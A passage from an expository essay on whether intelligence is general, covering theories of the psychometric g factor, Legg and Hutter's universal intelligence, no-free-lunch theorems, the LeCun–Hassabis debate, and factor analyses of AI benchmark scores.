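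A general genetic factor doesn't prove a common cause either. If Thomson is right, a gene that affects one element will affect every test that uses it. Under mutualism, a gene that directly helps only vocabulary will eventually help reasoning too. De la Fuente and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their results why the tests correlate. They linked 30 stretches of DNA to the general factor, but they also found 24, including three of the 30, whose effects on the tests did not follow the pattern expected of DNA that works through that factor.

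### Brain damage, training and rising scores

Brain damage can impair a person's spatial ability and leave their verbal ability intact, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this could not happen if people used one general ability for both. Jensen used similar cases against Thomson, arguing that if two abilities correlate because they share many elements, destroying the elements behind one should harm the other. These are good arguments against a single all-purpose faculty and against Thomson's large random pool of elements, but not against Jensen's battery, because one motor can break while another on the same battery keeps running.

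The location of the damage also matters. In a 2010 study by Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues, damage to particular frontal and parietal regions was associated with 6.5 times as much loss of fluid intelligence as the same amount of damage elsewhere. Damage to each region contributed separately to the loss. These results fit an explanation based on several executive processes better than one based on a property spread evenly through the brain.

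If *g* is a cause, it should in principle be possible to improve many abilities by raising it. Training has mostly failed to do this. Dalliard cites a 2013 meta-analysis in which working-memory training improved the trained skills for a short time but didn't carry over to other abilities. In a 2007 meta-analysis, people who retook IQ tests improved most on the tests with the lowest loadings on *g*. Dalliard sees these results as signs of a central capacity that practice doesn't change. But the same results could arise without such a capacity if people had only learned tricks for particular tasks. The results are also a problem for process overlap theory, unless the training failed to improve executive processes. They are less informative about mutualism, which needs only weak links between abilities, acting over years.

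Average IQ scores have risen from one generation to the next, a change known as the Flynn effect. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 points per generation on pattern puzzles, but only 2 or 3 points over half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. If the rise had come mainly from *g*, vocabulary and arithmetic should have improved much more. However, differences between generations may have different causes from differences among people of the same generation.

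Other animals don't go to school or learn to take tests, so a strong general factor in them would point towards a biological cause. In 2017 Judith Burkart and colleagues concluded that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but wanted more evidence that the factor measured it. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations from animal studies in 2020 and found an average of only 0.19. In pheasants, *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* found weak correlations between abilities and no significant genetic correlations, though the study had too little data to rule out genetic ones. Animal tests are also noisy, since a frightened bird, or one that isn't hungry, may do badly that day. These results give little support to the theory of a common biological cause, but they don't refute it.

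### Going round in a circle

The philosopher Akbay thinks intelligence research has made little progress because it has been circular, and calls this "degenerate bootstrapping". Binet chose questions that fitted children's ages and their teachers' judgments. Later psychologists checked new tests against old ones, extracted factors from the correlations among tests, and then judged new tests by how well they measured those factors. When Alan Kaufman based a battery on theories of how the brain processes information, critics complained that it did not measure the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. The definitions, tests and theories came to agree partly because psychologists had adjusted them to fit one another.

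Thermometer makers solved a similar circular problem gradually, as instruments and the understanding of heat improved each other. Akbay argues that intelligence researchers never solved theirs, because they had no independent theory or measurement to check their tests against. School grades are not an independent check, because test makers wanted their tests to agree with success at school.

This is a strong criticism of *g* as an explanation, but a weaker criticism of the scores. IQ tests weren't designed to predict mortality, yet the scores help to predict who will die younger, and the Woodcock-Johnson battery produced a strong general factor against its makers' intentions. Circularity therefore can't account for everything the tests show, although these findings don't establish what *g* is.

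Akbay makes a partial exception for brain-based research such as the parieto-frontal theory. This research is still circular when researchers look only for brain measurements that correlate with *g*, because they are then using *g* to decide which findings count, but it makes progress when they study how the brain learns and solves problems, whether or not the results match the psychologists' factors. In some early studies, for example, people with high scores showed less brain activity than others, but in a later study they showed more activity in the relevant networks when the task was hard. Finding out why would teach us something about thinking even if psychologists gave up *g*.

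### What would remain of *g*

The theories are compatible. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that a common cause, overlapping processes and mutual help may all contribute to the correlations. How well the comparison with phlogiston fits depends on how much each contributes.

If one property of the brain produces most of the correlations between test scores, *g* is more like temperature than phlogiston, because psychologists would have ranked people on something real before they could identify it.

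If Thomson's theory or mutualism is right, *g* is a real index but not a cause of test scores. Psychologists could still use it to predict exam results, just as economists use an index to follow prices. But it would be a mistake to say that Eva did well on a test because she has a high *g*, because her *g* would only sum up the abilities that produced her scores. The comparison with phlogiston would therefore apply only to the claim that *g* is a cause.

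Process overlap theory offers the closest parallel to the replacement of phlogiston by oxygen. Executive processes would explain much of what psychologists had attributed to *g*, as well as things *g* leaves unexplained, such as why someone can repeat an instruction and still fail to follow it. Psychologists could then stop treating *g* as a cause while still accepting that the tests correlate and keeping *g* as an index.

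## Whether any mind is general

The *g* factor describes how people differ from one another, so even a full explanation of it would not tell us how many kinds of thing one person can learn to do. LeCun and Hassabis argued about this breadth in December 2025. LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He called our sense of being general "simply an illusion". According to The Decoder, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general".

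Universal intelligence has an exact definition, which shows what it would take for a mind to be general without any limit.

### Success in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter set out the definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program, deals with an environment in turns. On each turn the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. The environment could be a maze, a game of chess or a stock market. The agent's universal intelligence is

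Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and μ is one environment.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
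- Σ means that we add up the results for all computable environments, which are those that a computer program could simulate. They can involve chance.

We have to weight the environments unequally, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when *k* is 5. We call 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

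They average over environments because success in a single environment can be luck. In their example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. A sensible person soon learns to say yes every time, but at the thirteenth note the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent person who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

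Two environments are enough to show how the formula works. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from the one it pressed last. Suppose this takes 5 bits to describe. The second is chess, which we'll say takes 15 bits, though the real figure would be far higher. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets 1 at chess and 0 in the button game. A simple program that learns which sequences of presses earn rewards gets 0 at chess and 0.9 in the button game. Deep Blue's score is 1/32,768, or 0.00003, and the simple learner's is 0.9/32, or 0.028. Legg and Hutter likewise expect very basic learning programs to outscore Deep Blue, because it can only play chess.

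Legg and Hutter, who defined universal intelligence, were less sure that people are general. Much of the human brain processes information from the human sense organs, so they wondered whether people would score much higher on their measure than some machine learning programs. LeCun's view that people are specialised is therefore compatible with their definition, and they had partly suggested it themselves.

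*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations is sensible when we don't know which explanation is true, but that doesn't mean success in a simple environment should count for more. Surgery would take a very long program to describe, yet most of us would want it to count for more than the button game.

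### The choice of reference machine

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because the calculation depends on the shortest program that describes each environment. To be sure that we had found it, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run for ever, and there is no general method for finding out which. Legg and Hutter reply that the mathematical definition of a random sequence has the same drawback, yet people still test sequences for randomness by checking them for many kinds of pattern. Similarly, testers could generate environments at random and see how an agent does in them. Their reply is reasonable, because we can often estimate a quantity that we can't calculate exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to make the definition usable in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

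A more serious problem is that *K* depends on the language in which we write the programs, or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs them. Suppose we switch to a machine that has the rules of chess built in. Chess now takes 3 bits to describe, and the button game takes 8. Deep Blue scores 1/8, or 0.125, and the simple learner scores 0.9/256, or 0.0035, so Deep Blue now ranks higher even though neither system has changed.

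For many purposes mathematicians can ignore the choice of machine, because any reference machine can imitate any other given a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of that program, to the complexity of anything. But even a few bits matter for the weights, because each bit halves or doubles them. A translation program of only 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

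Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the choice of reference machine could change which of two agents scored higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. They imagine an environment where one first action leads to "heaven", where the agent gets the maximum reward forever, and the other leads to "hell", where it never gets any. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

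"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of reference machine can ruin any agent's universal intelligence score. The score averages an agent's rewards over many environments, and the machine sets the weight of each one. A rigged machine gives most of the weight to an environment where the action the agent would take leads to hell, a state with no further reward. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. If the measure uses a rigged machine instead, AIXI scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. With another machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest score available. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

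They consider these reference machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one in practice. But no one has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. We could require a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but we would then have to choose the standard. We would still be choosing weights arbitrarily, now for infinitely many tests.

Without weights, we can't rank any agent above another across all possible environments. To rank higher, an agent would have to do at least as well as the other in every environment and better in at least one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that no other agent can earn more than AIXI in one environment without earning less in another. But Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every agent, because if two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. We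 therefore lose even the partial order we get from a list of tasks when one system is better than another on every task.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also says that you would not want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but passengers don't need it to do well there.

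### No free lunch

The heaven-and-hell environment has a counterpart in which the two actions have swapped outcomes. If both environments had the same weight, neither action would be better on average. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a much broader result of this kind in 1997, known as the no-free-lunch theorem.

The theorem is about searching a finite set of places, each of which holds one of a finite set of values. A problem assigns a value to every place. A search method chooses where to look next based on what it has found so far, and never looks in the same place twice. The theorem is that if we count every possible problem equally, any two search methods will find each sequence of values equally often after the same number of looks. Their average performance is therefore the same, however we score the values they find.

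Suppose that there are three boxes, each of which is empty or holds a coin, and that each searcher may open two. Ivo opens box 1 and then box 2. Jun opens box 3, then opens box 1 if there was a coin in box 3 and box 2 if there wasn't. There are eight possible arrangements:

| Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Coins Ivo finds | Coins Jun finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | empty | 0 | 0 |
| empty | empty | coin | 0 | 1 |
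| empty | coin | empty | 1 | 1 |
| empty | coin | coin | 1 | 1 |
| coin | empty | empty | 1 | 0 |
| coin | empty | coin | 1 | 2 |
| coin | coin | empty | 2 | 1 |
| coin | coin | coin | 2 | 2 |

Each of them finds eight coins in total. When every arrangement is equally likely, opening one box gives no information about the others, so Jun's method does no better by responding to what is in the first box, even though this makes it look cleverer.

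Now suppose there are always exactly two coins, in neighbouring boxes. Only two arrangements are left, and Ivo finds three coins across them while Jun finds two. Igel and Toussaint state the exact condition for a tie in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. When the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods tie if and only if any shuffle of the contents of the places turns each problem in the set into a problem that is also in the set. Our two arrangements fail this condition because a shuffle can separate the coins. If we add the arrangement with coins in boxes 1 and 3, the set meets the condition, and Ivo and Jun tie again with four coins each.

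Igel and Toussaint say that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition. Someone looking for the top of a hill in fog can walk uphill, because the height of the ground changes gradually. If we shuffled the heights, the slope would be useless as a guide.

So the theorem doesn't rule out a mind that is good at most of the problems the actual world presents. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says the theorems are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely. But he adds that it isn't enough to point out that the real world has structure. A method does well only if it suits that structure, and a searcher who expected coins to lie far apart would do badly if they were next to each other.

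The theorem also has a version for learning from examples. Scientists usually choose between methods by checking which one best predicts data it wasn't trained on. Wolpert imagines another scientist who always chooses the method that predicted worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two scientists do equally well. Nobody would choose methods the second way, which suggests that an average over all possible worlds has little to do with ours.

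Legg and Hutter say that the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence because they don't weight all environments equally. Wolpert objects that such replies merely assume that some problems are more likely than others. Both points are correct. Some agents can have higher universal intelligence than others only because Legg and Hutter assume that simple environments matter more.

Goldfeder and colleagues, whose 2026 paper develops LeCun's position, use the theorem to argue against defining AGI in terms of "true generality". They restate it in terms of resources, arguing that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks gives almost none to each. This argument differs from the theorem and is weaker, because it assumes that each task needs its own share. A child who learns to add, for example, has learned to do infinitely many sums. How many tasks one piece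 of learning will serve depends on what the tasks have in common, which we have to find out by examining them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but point out that it can also make a system worse at each of them.

### Learning new skills

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which avoids averaging over all environments. To compare two systems fairly, we have to account for what they knew at the start, how much they practised, and how different the new tasks were from anything they had practised. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. If two people play a new card game equally well, but one took ten games to get there and the other ten thousand,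 the first learned more efficiently.

One of the two speakers in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to it. A judge with forty years' experience might be slow to pick up a new subject and still handle a hard case with great intelligence. But for the question of breadth, Chollet is right to emphasise learning, since a machine can have many built-in skills and still be bad at learning new ones.

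Chollet's measure also depends on a choice of which tasks to include. If they include catching moths in the dark by listening for echoes, bats will do much better than people. Chollet accepts this, and proposes that researchers compare general AI with humans and give it similar starting knowledge. "General" then means broad by human standards. This kind of generality is less ambitious than universal intelligence, but researchers can test for it.

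### A sliver of all possible problems

Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argues that brains and today's large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape, and it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

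Human minds are universal in the sense that a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any computer program by hand, one step at a time, which a dog cannot do. But a home computer from the 1980s would also be universal in this sense if it had unlimited memory, and nobody thinks that such a computer had general intelligence. Being able to follow any program is also different from being able to learn. Someone could carry out every step of a program for predicting the weather without being able to write it.

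Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". For example, a rule could assign a yes or a no to every possible set of answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. There are 2³⁰ sets of answers, or about a billion, and most such rules have no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorising the whole list. At one entry per second, without sleep, that would take 34 years.

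But the same calculation shows that every finite mind, natural or artificial, can handle only a sliver of possible problems. With 100 questions, the list has about 10³⁰ entries, more than all the computers on Earth could store. Being confined to a sliver therefore doesn't make people specialised, unless every finite mind is. Nearly all the problems outside the sliver are also lists without a pattern, so there is nothing in them to understand. It would be more informative to know how much people can learn of the problems that do have a pattern.

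LeCun's favourite evidence that human intelligence isn't general is chess. He said on a podcast that "we suck" at it because we don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he said that if we had general intelligence, you couldn't buy a $30 gadget that beats you at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis said it was amazing that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

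People lose at chess to a gadget that can't do anything else. This shows that human ability has limits, even in a game that people invented and have studied for centuries, but it doesn't show that human ability is narrow. A decathlete will lose to a specialist in nearly every one of the ten events, and we still call the decathlete the all-rounder.

LeCun has a better argument than the one about chess. In an earlier talk, he pointed out that we can only think of problems that our minds are able to think of, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. If people judge their own breadth by listing problems they have noticed, they will leave out the ones they can't notice and overestimate their breadth. We can partly correct for this bias, because we have found some of our blind spots by studying animals and others by building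 machines that do things we can't.

### Submarines and moon rockets

The strongest case for human generality is that people have learned to do things they didn't evolve to do. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* makes this case on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface. Humans have gone faster and deeper in vehicles they designed. Our distant ancestors never had to build a moon rocket, so we must have learned that skill rather than inherited it ready-made.

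LeCun says human intelligence consists of what proved useful to our species as it evolved. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly say people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. If that range means particular tasks, such as finding food and keeping track of allies, then people have learned things outside it, such as rocketry. If it means broad abilities, such as planning and making tools, then it includes rocketry, but also most of what anyone would mean by general intelligence.

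They could answer that building a moon rocket takes thousands of specialists, who depend on centuries of written knowledge, so the breadth may belong to a society more than to any one mind. This weakens the example, but each of those specialists had to learn something that no hunter-gatherer knew, and ordinary people do the same. Most adults who try can learn to drive a car within months, and they can usually read, use money and work a phone as well. No other animal learns such a wide range of things, even when people raise it.

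*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* grants that people can't learn everything, but argues that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play chess but not even draughts. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, came from a family of algorithms that also learned to play chess and Atari video games extremely well. None of these programs could go to a shop and buy milk, but the later algorithms were more general than Deep Blue. We can say this without deciding how to weight different tasks, because they played chess better than Deep Blue and could learn games it couldn't play.

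In this example, though, it was the learning method that was general. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that had learned chess could not play Go, whereas a person who takes up Go can still play chess. So when someone calls an AI system general, they may mean either one trained system or the method that produced it.

An example on the same page illustrates what greater generality might be. Alice moves to a new town and memorises the routes from home to the hardware store, the grocery and the office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps even plan the streets of another town. Beth's knowledge is more general because she can reuse it. The example also partly supports Goldfeder and colleagues, since Alice, the specialist, can still be faster on her own routes.

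The page's rough description of generality does not give us a measure. According to the page, there is no mature theory of generality, and its writers cannot quantify environments and challenges well enough to turn the description into a definition. Degrees of generality also need not fit on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI systems, which far exceed people at some things and fall far below them at others. Such a system might be broader than a person in one respect and narrower in another.

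### Replacing generality with adaptability

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't. They propose to measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They say this is close to Chollet's definition, except that they don't call it general and don't want to use human performance as the benchmark.

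They expect specialised systems to outcompete general ones. In nature, an organism that does tolerably well everywhere tends to lose to one suited to local conditions, and they think AI systems face similar pressure from the market. They say, for example, that we shouldn't use the same AI to fold proteins and to fold laundry. This seems to conflict with a definition that requires a system able to surpass people at everything people do. The two are compatible if one adaptable method produces many specialists, as with DeepMind's game players, but then the method itself is very general.

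Learning speed is worth measuring, and for any one task we can measure it in hours or attempts. But the new definition still needs a list of tasks. Outside the human domain, Goldfeder and colleagues include only tasks that have "utility", to keep out an infinite number of useless ones, and they leave others to define utility. They call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument. That is hard to accept, because one system may learn some tasks faster while another learns other tasks faster, and which is more adaptable then depends on which tasks are useful. Their definition therefore requires a choice about what counts as useful, just as Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine and Chollet a scope of tasks.

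### Which parts of the dispute are about words

LeCun and Hassabis agree more than their tone suggests. Both accept that people can't do everything and that finite systems have to specialise to some degree. LeCun also told Manyika that machines will certainly one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and said there was "a question of vocabulary" about what to call this.

Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "general". In ordinary English it means wide-ranging. A general store doesn't stock everything, and a general practitioner sends some patients to a specialist. So Chollet can say that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense without contradicting himself, though Goldfeder and colleagues think he does. LeCun's claim that human intelligence is "not general at all" is true only if we give the word a much stricter meaning.

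Their complaint about circularity is stronger. If we define generality as what humans have, then "humans are general" is true by definition, and we learn nothing about humans from it. The definition can still be useful for comparing other things with us. When the metre was defined as the length of a metal bar in Paris, people could use the bar to measure a table, even though they would have learned nothing by measuring the bar against itself.

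Other parts of the dispute are about facts. One is how far human learning extends beyond the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. Psychologists could test this by inventing tasks that have a clear pattern but resemble nothing in nature, such as finding the way through a four-dimensional maze, and seeing how fast people improve. If people improved on most such tasks, LeCun's claim that human generality is an illusion would look much weaker. If they got nowhere unless they could turn the task into something familiar, he would have a good case. Another is how much worse a mind does at each task because it can do many, which researchers can study by comparing specialists with all-rounders that had the same resources. Breadth alone doesn't show whether a mind's abilities come from one source or many separate ones, since a large enough collection of specialised skills could also cover a great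 deal.

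## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers test whether AI models' abilities are correlated, as people's are, by using the psychologists' method with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, calculate the correlations between the columns, and run a factor analysis. If models that do well at coding also tend to do well at history questions and arithmetic, the analysis will produce an AI general factor.

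Ryan Burnell and colleagues tried this in 2023 with 29 language models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. But 29 models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the next study used far more models.

For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) downloaded scores for 3,862 models in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. Many were near copies, because people often take a published model, train it a little more and upload it under a new name. Ilić and Gignac removed the near duplicates in several rounds, partly by comparing names and sizes, leaving 591 models. Their twelve tests included school arithmetic problems and a common-sense test that asks, for example, what a woman with a bucket is likely to do next when her dog keeps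 running away from its bath.

The scores correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests, and a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. Gignac has proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should mean this pattern of positive correlations, called the positive manifold, instead of a level of ability. Under that definition, which differs from what most people mean by the term, a group of very weak models could have AGI if those that scored higher on one test also tended to score higher on the others. In the study itself, Ilić and Gignac used the term "artificial general ability" and left open whether the models have intelligence or only achievement, like that of a pupil who has learned the syllabus.

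### One large factor in several datasets

Later studies relied on a few collections of scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested thousands of downloadable models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that also tests the leading commercial models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used scores collected mainly from developers' own reports. The research organisation Epoch AI compared benchmarks in its own database.

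| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | factor analysis | three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | factor analysis | general factor with 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | factor analysis | five factors, the first with 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | factor analysis | one factor with 75% of total variance |
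| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 models, 6 benchmarks | factor analysis of single questions | general factor, plus one factor for each benchmark |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | principal components | first component with 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | factor analysis | first of three factors with 74.5% of common variance |
| Epoch AI | 17 benchmarks (15 by its methods note) | rank correlations | median correlation of 0.73 |

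Some of these percentages are shares of total variance, and others are shares of common variance, which is only the part that the extracted factors explain together. If only one factor is extracted, it always accounts for 100 percent of the common variance, even if it is weak. Shares of total variance are easier to compare with the human results. They range from about 66 to 90 percent in these studies, compared with roughly 40 to 46 percent for people, although principal component analysis gives higher figures than factor analysis.

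The number of factors depends partly on the rule for when to stop extracting them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using a fairly lenient rule. A stricter rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in tables of random numbers. Each benchmark contributes one unit of variance, so Zhu's twelve benchmarks had twelve units in total. The first component accounted for 9.53 units, while in random tables of the same size it rarely exceeds 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, less than the 1.57 that chance can produce, so Zhu kept one factor. Kearns kept five under the same rule, but had thousands of models, and a large sample can reveal factors too small to detect among Zhu's 96.

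The pattern also appears in creative tasks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains, and a single factor explained 81.5 percent of the variance. It still explained 76.8 percent after an adjustment for fluid reasoning, which the paper presents as evidence that creativity is more than just general capability. That inference is doubtful, because a measure of reasoning captures general capability imperfectly, and whatever it misses would remain in the creativity scores.

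### Later and larger models

A strong factor can appear even if being good at one task has nothing to do with being good at another. Here are invented scores for six models:

| Model | Released | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| Q | 2023 | 30 | 40 |
| R | 2023 | 40 | 20 |
| S | 2026 | 70 | 80 |
| T | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| U | 2026 | 90 | 70 |

Across all six models, maths and coding scores correlate at 0.86. Within each year, the correlation is −0.5, and the best model at maths is the worst at coding. The high overall correlation comes entirely from the three years of progress between the two groups.

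Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two in the same order. Another Epoch benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability for benchmarks to rank them differently. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), another paper by Zhu, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between a single capability scale and release date across 757 models.

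Spearman faced a similar problem, because older boys do better in every subject, so he corrected for age. The equivalent for AI is date adjustment. Researchers fit a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, subtract it, and correlate what is left. In the invented table this amounts to subtracting each year's average, which leaves the correlation of −0.5. The 2026 models really are better at both tasks, but removing that progress lets researchers test whether a model that is unusually good at maths for its date also tends to be unusually good at coding.

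Size has a similar effect. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and larger models tend to do better at most things. Kearns examined 19 tasks from one benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and size accounted for 47 percent of the variance in models' scores on the largest factor. After Kearns subtracted the effect of size from the scores on each task, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

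Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. When Kearns included size in the analysis, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 72 percent to 41, and the next factor had 36. But Kearns had also rescaled the scores in that analysis, which gave more weight to differences near the guessing rate and near a perfect score. Rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 percent, so the drop came almost entirely from the rescaling. The fall in the average correlation is better evidence about size, and it suggests that size explains part of the factor.

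Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rises steadily with model size. Most factors specific to one benchmark hardly rise with size, though the one for a test of broad knowledge does. After controlling for the general factor, they found that how well a model follows instructions depended on how its developers had tuned it, not on its size.

### Did reasoning models break up the factor?

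Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the factor has changed over time. The full table has 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with more than half the cells empty. For the main comparison Krakauer used the 22 models that had scores on four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths and coding, and divided them into four periods:

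| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that all abilities rose together in the second period because every developer was training bigger models on more text. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, then arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They improved on earlier models more in maths and science than in recalling facts, and the general factor began to split.

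The last row can't support this, because it rests on four models, which Krakauer says are too few for parallel analysis. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period to remove any real relation between benchmarks, the first component still reached 64 percent about one time in twenty. Chance would produce 64 percent more often with only four models, so that figure probably means little.

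Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It reports 28 correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs; 28 pairs would take eight. For the battery of five benchmarks, it reports an average correlation of 0.82 and a first component with 90 percent of the variance. When all the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as these do, the first component's share is (1 + 4*r*) / 5, where *r* is the average correlation. An average of 0.82 gives 86 percent, and 90 percent would need an average of 0.875. In the last period, the four benchmarks have a total variance of 4, but the first two components add up to 4.44, with 2.56 (64 percent) for the first and 1.88 for the second. The most likely cause is that one step of the calculation divides by the number of models and another by one fewer. With four models, that would inflate the second component by a third, from 1.41 to 1.88.

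Krakauer has better evidence of a decline across the two middle periods. With a fifth benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer attributes this to real differences between models, arguing that scores have little time to rise within a period. But the second period lasted thirteen months and the third six, so progress had more time to inflate the earlier figure. Many scores were also approaching 100 percent by 2024, which shrinks the differences between models and can weaken the correlations between benchmarks.

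Krakauer also reports that abilities trade off against each other once the general factor is removed, but the removal itself makes the correlations between benchmarks negative. The average correlation between the five benchmarks after this step was −0.24. If we subtract a model's average from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a high one has to go with low ones elsewhere. For five equally weighted benchmarks, the average correlation is then about −0.25 whatever the models are like. When Krakauer removed only the trend over time, all ten correlations stayed positive, from 0.47 to 0.90.

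The general factor is still strong in more recent data. In March 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues reported that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variance. In Zhu's scores from July 2026, long after reasoning models had become common, the first component explained 79 percent. These studies used different benchmarks from Krakauer's, so they don't rule out a modest decline, but a lasting collapse after 2024 should have been visible in them.

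### Tests with thresholds fixed in advance

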